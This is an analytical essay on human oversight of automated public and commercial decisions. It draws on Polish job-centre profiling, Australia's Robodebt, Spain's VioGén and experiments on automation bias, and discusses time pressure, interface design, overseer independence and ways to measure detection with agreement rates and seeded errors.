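Changing the category the system assigned took an adviser more work than accepting it. She had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could then inspect her reasons.

She also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question. Spending two minutes on a justification would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half.

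Some of the questions needed a proper conversation. One asked what the job seeker would do to improve his chances of finding work, and the possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract. The ministry recommended that advisers not show job seekers the list, so a person could lose out because he did not think of an answer. If he said he would move abroad for a good enough salary, the adviser had to decide on the spot whether that counted as a yes. Interviews often took place in shared offices, where it was hard for the adviser and the job seeker to concentrate.

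AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also attributes the low override rate mainly to lack of time, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Automation bias does not fully explain the rate, because the advisers were critical of the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on oversight focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. She groups the influences on the Polish advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

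The override rate understates how much the advisers influenced the results, because they could also choose which answers to enter. The software offered 22 reasons why someone might find it difficult to take up work, but these did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For homeless people, one adviser ticked "too much competition" if their only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if they were dirty. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third category whatever their score.

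In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such practices as working around the system without overtly correcting it. These workarounds were quick and required no justification. But job seekers could not see what the adviser had ticked, so they could not object, and the adviser's discretion did not always help them. Anyone who later checked the records would have found a questionnaire with an uncorrected result and no sign that the adviser had decided the outcome beforehand.

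With more time, the advisers could have asked every question and written justifications, but people in the third category would still have had little to apply for, because the programmes meant for them barely existed.

### The data behind an output

A bare number is hard to review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which means little to an assessor who does not know what it is based on or how other people score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied verbatim transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range, apparently in response to this problem. This may be sensible, because a middling score gives them no clear reason to act or to leave a family alone. But it also means that the score was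 of little use for these families, where staff may most need help.

Algorithms may use hundreds or thousands of data points, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that too much data can overwhelm an overseer, while too little leaves her unable to decide well. A workable compromise would be to show her the few inputs that most affected the output, each next to its source document, and to provide the rest on request. A caseworker who sees "monthly income: £4,000" beside a payslip for £400 can find the error even if she has only two minutes for the case.

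She then needs to be able to correct the recorded income as well as the decision. If she approves the claim but the wrong figure stays in the record, the system may flag the same person again next month, and another caseworker may not notice the error. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore suggests that organisations check whether assessors can correct data, add to it or request more.

Even expert overseers need time and tools to challenge a system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect advice in several cases. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

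### When an explanation helps

A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers the whole system. For a refused loan, a local explanation might list the facts that lowered the applicant's score, or show that the bank would have approved the loan if his income had been £200 higher (a counterfactual explanation). A global explanation describes how the system generally weighs factors such as income and debts. If the model is a short set of rules, the overseer can follow the calculation. If it is too complex to follow, developers use techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate afterwards how much each input contributed. The EDPS notes that many scholars therefore prefer simple models for high-stakes decisions.

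A calculation can be easy to follow and still give the wrong result. The Polish algorithm only added up points, which anyone can check. But the ministry had set the formula to divide the unemployed into groups of planned sizes, and had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. An adviser who learned that a man was in the third category because he had 61 points would have had an accurate explanation, but still not known whether training would help him.

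Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong output. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and others, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

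A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others was more encouraging. According to the EDPS, people valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they had something to gain, such as money, and the findings suggest that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. Simplicity helped in this study but did harm in the other, likely because a simple explanation helps only if the overseer can check it against something. She can check "Refused because declared income is too high" against the payslip. "Refused because the applicant resembles people who did not repay" is just as simple, but she cannot check it and may find it convincing.

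Language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong output as easily as for a right one. If a bank has a language model explain a credit score produced by another system, the text may not describe how that system reached the score. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, flawed recommendations from ChatGPT misled trained doctors, but the trial did not compare recommendations with and without reasons, so it cannot show whether the reasoning made the errors more persuasive. A controller could test this on its own staff by giving them some wrong outputs with written explanations and some without. It could also require every explanation to cite a source document for each fact, so that overseers can check it.

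### What the screen shows first

Because of anchoring, the first thing an overseer sees can affect the rest of her review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objects to showing fraud risk scores in red, because red suggests guilt before anyone has looked at the file. Even a seemingly neutral order can influence who is investigated. If software lists people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer, only because assessors reach the first names while they still have time. Shuffling the list would solve this.

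Leaving out important information can be worse. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens blames the USS *Vincennes* disaster on the interface, while Kahn and colleagues attribute it to the crew's rejection of a correct answer. The regulator says the screen did not show the aircraft's direction clearly or its speed at all, so the crew had to compare data by hand and do sums in their heads or on scrap paper. Both explanations may be right, since people under stress are less likely to trust a system whose display they cannot easily read.

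The Dutch regulator also suggests ways to stop reviews becoming routine. A system could describe separate risks of theft, burglary and vandalism instead of giving one general score, which makes the assessor think about what the person might do. An organisation could also add randomly chosen people to the list of those the system has flagged, so that assessors cannot assume everyone on it is suspicious. It has to be careful with such variations, because assessors may decide similar cases differently if they are shown in different ways.

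The most thorough change is to hide the system's output until the overseer has recorded her own judgment. The EDPS reports that some hospitals encourage radiologists to work this way. This protects against anchoring on the system's figure, and the difference between the overseer's first and final answers shows how far the system influenced her. But it removes most of the time saving, because she has to assess the whole case herself. If the benefits office did this for every claim, each would take the full 15 minutes. Doing it for a random 5% of claims would take 125 hours a week, the work of about four full-time staff, and would protect only those 500 claimants.

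### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

Extra work discourages people from correcting an AI's errors, and advisers using the Polish software had to do it only when they disagreed with the software. A fairer design would require a short reason whether they agreed or disagreed. If giving a reason took one minute per claim, the benefits office would need about five more caseworkers, so it might require reasons only when a decision harms the claimant.

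Overseers also need options beyond accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that an algorithm may let an assessor answer only yes or no where she could previously have arranged a tailored solution. A caseworker might want to approve part of a claim, wait for a missing document or pass the file to a specialist. If she can only accept or reject recommendations, she will probably accept some that she would rather have changed.

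Caseworkers can pass on a difficult case only if a colleague has time to take it. For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first, either by reviewing the first decision or by assessing the case without seeing it. Separate assessment protects better against anchoring, because a colleague's opinion can influence a reviewer just as a score can. If the benefits office had two people spend six minutes each on every claim, it would need 2,000 hours a week. A second six-minute assessment of only the 500 most difficult claims would take 50 hours, or about one full-time and one part-time caseworker. Informal advice also takes time, and a caseworker with a target of two minutes per claim is unlikely to start a ten-minute conversation about one of them.

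### Stopping the whole system

Some faults are too widespread to correct one decision at a time. Suppose a caseworker notices that the system is refusing everyone whose employer has recently changed its name. She can correct the claims on her own screen, but her colleagues are reviewing hundreds of others and may not have noticed, so someone must be able to stop the system. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in American public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, describes oversight as having, in theory, "actual power to intercede" in a system's operations and decisions.

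The caseworker can use that power only if they know whom to call and that person has a technical way to stop the system at once. The office also needs a plan for the claims that keep arriving. If it has kept only the ten or so caseworkers required for two-minute reviews, they can decide about 1,330 claims a week by hand at 15 minutes each. More than 8,600 people would have to wait, some of them without money for rent. The more staff an office cuts after automating, the harder it is to go a week without the system, and managers who know this will hesitate to stop it even when they have good reason to suspect a fault.

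A partial stop is often more realistic. The office could hold back refusals while approvals continue, return to an earlier version of the software, or switch the system off only for claimants whose employers have changed their names. The EDPS also wants systems to have built-in limits that halt them or change how they act in conditions they cannot handle. These limits can work before anyone notices a problem, but only if the designers foresaw it.

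Polish job centres could not stop using their profiling system because the law required it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of the centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. The government did not abolish it until 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the ministry, should have decided which data the system could use.

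## Independence: freedom to disagree with the system and the employer

A caseworker with enough time, the right documents and a working override may still let through a decision she believes is wrong. To be independent, she needs authority to override the system, protection from penalties for using it, and distance from the organisation's interest in the outcome. An employer can grant the authority in a job description without providing the protection or the distance.

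The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims on behalf of insurers. The insurers save money when it rejects claims, so it instructs both its assessors and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Suppose an assessor thinks the algorithm was wrong to reject a claim for water damage. She has authority, because her job description and the software both allow her to reverse the rejection. But she lacks protection if her manager questions every payout and never a rejection. If her bonus also depends on keeping payouts low, she lacks distance, because she gains when the policyholder loses. An inspector who checked only her job description and the software would conclude that she was free to decide.

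The EDPS points out that operators may leave a decision alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. This fear can be rational even when the operator thinks the system is probably wrong. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the policyholder deserves payment. If she overrides the rejection, there is a 30% chance that she has made a mistake, and the records will show that it was hers. If she lets the rejection stand, an error will probably never come to light, and if it does, she can blame the algorithm.

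Outside overseers can be independent but lack authority. The external advisers on Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm, which relied on schools' past results, had no authority to change the exams regulator's decisions. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent.

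### Recruiters and bankers with fair and biased advice

The EDPS cites *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as evidence that employees put their company's interests before fairness. The study combined a large experiment with a small set of interviews, and this finding comes from the interviews.

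In the experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as job and loan applicants. For the job task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the loan task, they received money that tripled in value and then chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

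Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, about a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and about a third saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

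The warning made little difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they rated the two equally fair. They did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although their pay depended on the applicant's performance and the AI predicted it better than they did. Recruiters with the generic AI picked people who had solved about 60 sums on average, whereas the people it recommended had solved about 65.

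The AI still affected who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, Italians did worse, but the effect on women is less clear. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues write that the generic AI turned the advantage for women into a disadvantage. One analysis in the longer report, however, finds only that the bias against men shrank. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices, about equally with and without AI. An employer that saw its staff disagree with a system this often might wrongly conclude that they were immune to its biases.

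None of these participants had a manager or a company policy to follow, so the experiment did not test what happens when an employer's interest conflicts with fairness. The researchers explored this in interviews with 13 volunteers, some of whom also joined workshops. The volunteers generally thought their role was to represent their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

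The Commission states in its summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that professionals "often" put company interests first. That is a strong claim to base on 13 volunteers' descriptions of what they would do. However, interviewees usually try to appear fair, so their frankness makes the finding more believable. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They may feel that the responsibility lies with whoever told them to use it.

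### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put an employer's interest ahead of its staff's doubts on a far larger scale. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department used the tax office's figures for the whole year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme averaged a person's annual earnings over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported all their wages, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

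A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully report no earnings. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would attribute A$500 of unreported earnings to each fortnight on benefits and calculate that she had been overpaid. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

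Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers, then decided whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, according to passages from the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the department could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. People who failed to disprove the figures automatically got a debt, and possibly a 10% penalty.

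According to the EDPS, by contrast, employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices and could override them, but many processed notices without proper review because managers set targets for volume. The evidence of this pressure is good. Karen Harfield, a general manager in the department, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, as reported in The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). But the inquiry's description of the design suggests a more basic fault. The department had removed the officer's investigation from the process, so in many cases employees probably had no real review to neglect. The EDPS account may fit the cases that staff did handle, but by attributing the failure to the overseers' wrong intentions, it gives too little weight to the people who designed their work.

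*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 because the robodebt proposal was going forward without testing. Other public servants said they had felt silenced, and some left. According to SBS News, a later investigation by the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) found that intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. The APSC describes the people it investigated as highly experienced, with impeccable reputations, but says that many concentrated on delivering savings and lost their objectivity.

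The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the Department of Social Services' advice that it was unlawful. The scheme began as a pilot that year and covered debts dating back to 2010–11. In November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke the law, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

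By then, the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, roughly A$1,900 each, according to The New Daily (2024), which also reports a link to several suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation to settle a class action, but about 45% of the claimants received less than A$100, according to SBS News. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

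### Protecting overseers from reprisal

An employer's written promise not to penalise overseers for overriding the system may help protect them from open penalties such as dismissal. It does less to prevent subtler ones, such as a missed promotion, an unpopular shift or a temporary contract that is not renewed. The EDPS counts stable contracts and fair wages among the foundations of effective oversight, and these may matter more to an overseer on a three-month contract than a formal right to disagree.

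Reviewing overrides is a common recommendation, but it can make overseers feel less safe disagreeing with the system. The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to record and analyse every override. Gaudeul and colleagues want overrides reviewed for bias, with good reason, because their participants sometimes departed from the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But Polish advisers rarely changed a job seeker's category, partly because the ministry could inspect every change. If an employer examines only overrides, its staff will learn that agreeing with the system is the safe choice. The employer should also examine a similar number of cases in which the overseer agreed, and ask for reasons in those cases too.

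Protection also achieves little if managers ignore what overseers tell them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, and procedures for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. An officer with authority and protection can correct the debt she is reviewing, but she needs her managers to act if the same fault affects other people's debts.

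### A second overseer

Four-eyes review, in which a second person checks the first, can help greatly or do harm, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each overseer notices 60% of a system's wrong refusals, and their misses are unrelated.

| Rule | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 40% |
| Two overseers, and either can reverse the refusal | 16% |
| Two overseers, and both must agree to reverse it | 64% |

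An employer that requires a second signature for every override therefore makes oversight worse for the people refused, though it can call this an extra safeguard. The 16% is also optimistic, because two overseers with the same manager and the same target will tend to miss the same cases. Together they may do little better than one.

The EDPS checklist proposes that organisations have a documented way to break ties between overseers, with escalation to senior management where necessary. Escalation is a weak safeguard if senior managers want fewer payouts, because they are less independent of the organisation's interests than the overseers are.

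Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring agreement makes sense here because the default is to leave the person alone. If each checker would confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16% of them.

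The rule does not require much independence from the employer. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. EU or national law can also lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. The EU has postponed this rule, along with other high-risk duties, until December 2027.

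### Rotation and appeals to someone new

The EDPS recommends rotating operators between tasks so that they do not become habituated. This may keep them alert, but it hardly makes them more independent, since they still have the same employer and often the same targets. It also moves people off a system just when they have learned where it fails. Rotation is more useful for auditors and members of review panels, who may grow close to the organisation they inspect. But if the organisation can renew their fixed terms, they have a reason to please it, so a single term would be safer.

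A data subject who appeals should get a different reviewer, because most people are reluctant to find their own mistakes. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller" but does not require the reviewer to be new to the case. A colleague of the first overseer can review the case without having to defend an earlier decision, but still works for the organisation that benefits from a refusal.

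A court or tribunal is more independent of the agency, but it normally decides one case at a time. If the agency accepts a ruling against it without changing its practice, the ruling helps only the person who brought the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency now responsible for benefits identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also called for the new tribunal to publish its important social security decisions so that other people could rely on them.

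### What the Ombudsman was not told

External auditors still depend on the organisation for information, even though they do not depend on it for promotion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government bodies, examined Robodebt in early 2017 while the department had it paused. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The scheme then resumed and continued until 2019.

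The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. At a meeting in January 2017, an official did not mention legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false claim that it concerned a different proposal, but without the instructions to the lawyers that would have disproved this claim. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that this official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as had another who misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found too little admissible evidence to prosecute either official, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

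An external audit can therefore clear a bad system. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on agency heads and public servants to do their best to assist the Ombudsman, a stronger power to obtain information, and a log of communications during investigations. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would be harder to mislead if it could choose which files to examine and speak to frontline staff without their managers present.

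### Laux's six principles

Johann Laux, a scholar of AI regulation, assumes that overseers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea of institutionalised distrust, which holds that people can trust democratic institutions because these have built-in checks against bad behaviour. The table lists Laux's six principles for overseeing automated decisions, as the EDPS summarises them, along with how each might have worked in Robodebt.

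| Principle | What it requires | Likely effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A detailed report on why the organisation needs the system and what it should achieve | Useful if published. The written proposal to Cabinet left out the averaging. |
| Periodic mandates | Limited terms or rotation for overseers such as auditors and review panels | Small. The Ombudsman lacked information, and a successor would have lacked it too. |
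| Collective decision-making | Several people or bodies take part in oversight | Uncertain. One of the two departments involved had advised that averaging was unlawful, and the scheme still went ahead. |
| Limited institutional competence | Narrow mandates, so that no organisation gathers too much power | Possibly large. One department developed the scheme, ran it and demanded the money. |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can challenge organisations in court | Large but late. A class action led to a settlement after years of wrongful debts. |
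| Transparency | Disclosure of how oversight works, how it performs in tests and whether it is genuine | Large if honest. Recipients would have learned that no officer had confirmed their earnings. |

The principles do little to make an individual overseer braver, but they make oversight depend less on her. Justification and transparency work only if the organisation tells the truth, so they need courts or auditors who can demand documents. Laux's proposal is also expensive and would be excessive for minor decisions that the organisation can easily reverse.

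### The data protection officer

The GDPR already protects data protection officers against their employers. Public bodies must appoint an officer, as must organisations whose main activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. Under Article 38, the controller may not instruct officers on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. Officers report directly to the highest level of management, and the controller must give them the resources they need. They may have other duties only if these do not create a conflict of interests.

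The GDPR gives no such protection to the loan officer or caseworker who checks individual decisions. The data protection officer could not easily take over these checks. One person could not read thousands of files, and her job under Article 39 is to advise the controller, monitor its compliance and cooperate with the regulator. The GDPR gives her no power to grant a loan or cancel a debt, and if the bank gave her that power, she would have to monitor her own decisions. The Court of Justice held in February 2023, in case C-453/21, that a conflict exists when the data protection officer's other tasks involve determining the purposes and means of processing personal data. Deciding a single application may not go that far, but designing the bank's review procedure could.

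Controllers could still give their overseers some of these protections. A bank must be able to tell a loan officer its lending criteria, so she cannot be free from all instructions. But it could forbid managers from telling her how to decide a particular case or how many overrides are acceptable, and let her go directly to senior management if they try.

### Can an employee ever be independent?

A sceptic can object that an employee who sincerely shares her employer's aims will decide in its favour even if she is protected. The volunteers in the Joint Research Centre's interviews did not need threats to side with their companies, because they regarded it as their job. The employer also pays the overseer's salary, sets the criteria she applies and decides on her promotion.

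Professional duties can give overseers some independence from their employer. Doctors, lawyers and public servants often work for an organisation while owing duties to patients, courts or the law. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) considers lawfulness a bedrock value of public service and argues that officials must clearly advise ministers against unlawful action. Yet he places major responsibility for Robodebt's illegality on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. Their strong professional duties did not stop the scheme. Such duties probably work better when an official can appeal to someone outside her own line of management.

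Hiring outsiders does not guarantee independence either. The intermediary in the insurance example is a separate business, but it depends on the insurers for work and gives its assessors the instructions that compromise them. An employee with a permanent contract might be freer to disagree than a contractor who hopes for renewal.

The objection is also weaker when the employer loses money from the errors that hurt the data subject. A bank that refuses a customer who would have repaid loses the interest, so it has a reason to let a loan officer correct the refusal. But an insurer that rejects a valid claim keeps the money, and Robodebt's wrong debts counted as savings until the government had to repay what it had collected. An employee can be a good safeguard against errors her employer wants to find, but where the errors are profitable, the data subject also needs a reviewer whom the employer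 does not pay, who can see the whole file and change the result.

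## How to measure whether oversight works

Controllers that worry about rubber-stamping usually look at the agreement rate, the share of cases in which overseers follow the system. In a widely quoted example, Spanish police officers reportedly accept 95% of the risk levels that a tool called VioGén gives to victims of domestic violence. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system. They may be, but a perfect overseer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was wrong in 5% of cases.

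### Where Spain's 95% comes from

VioGén dates from 2007. A police officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the attacker and the woman he attacked. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman gets.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, took the 95% from Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. It did not measure how often officers accept this level itself because the interior ministry never gave it the data. At one point the audit also says that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that officers accept the level 95% of the time. About half the Polish advisers, for example, had changed a category at least once, but they did so very rarely.

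Spanish officials also gave the New York Times a figure of about 95%, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation. The officials may have made a new count or repeated a ten-year-old one.

The rules Eticas describes allowed officers to raise a risk level but not lower it. This protected women from officers who underestimated the danger, but it also inflated the agreement rate. An officer who thought VioGén's risk level was too high had to accept it, and her acceptance counted as agreement.

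Spain has since replaced the tool with VioGén-2, which has been in use since October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The police protocol for it, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), abolishes the level "no appreciable risk" and keeps low, medium, high and extreme. The officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the system, but she can still only raise the level. She can also fill in the questionnaire again for up to 72 hours, to replace "don't know" answers with facts, and only the last version counts. But an officer who disliked a result could change an answer until the level suited her, and a count of final versions would record this as agreement.

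The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Spanish police work now. The current dispute is about the risk levels VioGén assigns. In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). Official figures for the end of that month show 1,046 such cases among 106,992 (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). The interior ministry is preparing a new protocol with additional risk factors, but the next government will have to introduce it (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

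### Deaths as a test of the scores

The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. This is a serious failure for those women, but the scores may still have been useful. According to Eticas, 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. If the proportion was similar in the years of the killings, women with higher scores were far more likely to be killed, as we would expect if the scores worked.

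Researchers can't work out from the deaths how often officers should have overridden VioGén either, because police give more protection to women with higher scores. A woman in great danger may survive because her high score correctly led police to protect her, and her case then looks like a false alarm in the statistics. Researchers can't remove the protection from some women to see what would happen. Most organisations that make predictions about people have a milder version of this problem. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

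### Two overseers with nearly the same agreement rate

A simple model shows what the agreement rate leaves out. It assumes that each decision is yes or no, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. It needs three quantities:

- p, the system's error rate;
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides;
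- f, the wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she overrides.

The errors that remain are the wrong outputs she misses plus the correct outputs she spoils:

final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

She agrees with the system whenever she does not override it, so:

agreement rate = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

The table applies this to 10,000 benefit claims and a system that is wrong in 5% of them. The careless overseer detects 30% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct outputs. For the careful overseer, the figures are 80% and 0.4%.

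| | No overseer | Careless overseer | Careful overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 150 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 500 | 350 | 100 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 190 | 38 |
| Errors that remain | 500 | 540 | 138 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 96.6% | 95.6% |

The two overseers' agreement rates differ by one percentage point, but the careless overseer leaves almost four times as many errors. Claimants as a group would be slightly better off without her. A manager who saw only her 340 overrides might well praise her for thinking independently.

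An overseer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. The careless overseer was right in 150 of 340 overrides (44%), and the careful one in 400 of 438 (91%). A controller can therefore tell whether an overseer helps on balance by having someone check her overrides, without knowing how many errors she missed.

At an agreement rate of exactly 95%, this system could leave anywhere from zero to 1,000 errors. It would leave none if the overseer overrode exactly the 500 wrong outputs, and 1,000 if she accepted all of those and overrode 500 correct ones.

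The agreement rate sets an upper limit on how many errors an overseer can have corrected, because she cannot correct more outputs than she overrides. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and she agrees with 99% of its outputs, she has corrected at most a fifth of its errors. In the Polish system's early period, advisers changed 0.58% of categories. If 5% of the categories were wrong, the advisers formally corrected at most 12% of the errors.

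If the system's error rate is unknown, frequent agreement between overseer and system can mean either that the system is accurate or that the overseer is missing its errors. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias that police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. Automation bias could explain how often they followed the tool, but the frequency alone doesn't prove it.

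Changes in how often overseers agree with the system can be more informative than the agreement rate itself. Estévez Mendoza, cited by Eticas, observed that Spanish officers relied more on automated decisions when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If overseers agree more often when they have more files per shift, while the system and the type of case stay the same, they are probably checking less.

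The model is too simple for some systems. If a system has four risk levels, an officer may raise a woman's level from low to medium when it should be high. This counts as an override, but the level is still wrong. The model also treats all errors as equally bad. A benefits office should calculate the rates separately for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, because an overseer may be good at catching fraud but poor at noticing that an honest claimant has lost her income.

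### Seeded errors

A controller can measure detection directly by placing known mistakes among the cases and counting how many the overseer catches. This is an established practice in airport security. Software projects a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it. The software then shows her whether she caught or missed the fictional weapon and records the result. Her employer can calculate her detection rate because it knows exactly how many fictional weapons there were, which it can never know about real ones.

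A benefits office could do the same with 100 files in which the system's recommendation is known to be wrong. If overseers catch 80, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If they catch 30, the margin is about 9 points. One hundred files are therefore enough to distinguish an overseer who catches most errors from one who misses most of them, but too few to show that a training course raised detection from 75% to 80%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points at an 80% detection rate would require almost 700 files. If ten overseers share the 100 files, each reviews only ten, which is too few to rank them fairly.

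Testing with seeded errors does not measure wrongful overrides, which happen only when the system is right. The careful overseer wrongly overrides 0.4% of correct outputs, so even 1,000 correct test files would produce only about four such cases. Checking the real overrides is more efficient, because there are few enough for someone to read them all.

The results also depend on which errors the controller seeds. Even if it uses real mistakes from the past, somebody must have noticed them, so the test leaves out errors that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to find. Adding errors may also make overseers more alert than usual. Adding 100 errors to 10,000 claims that already contain 500 makes little difference. If the claims contained only 50, the addition would triple the number of errors, and the measured detection rate would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

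### Real people in the test files

A fictional gun may delay a passenger for a minute, but a false refusal inserted into a live benefit claim could leave someone without rent money if the overseer misses it, and the careless overseer would miss 70 out of 100. A deliberately lowered risk score could be fatal for a victim of domestic violence. The EDPS checklist accepts such tests, which it calls "anomaly injections", only if they don't affect individuals or make operators perform worse.

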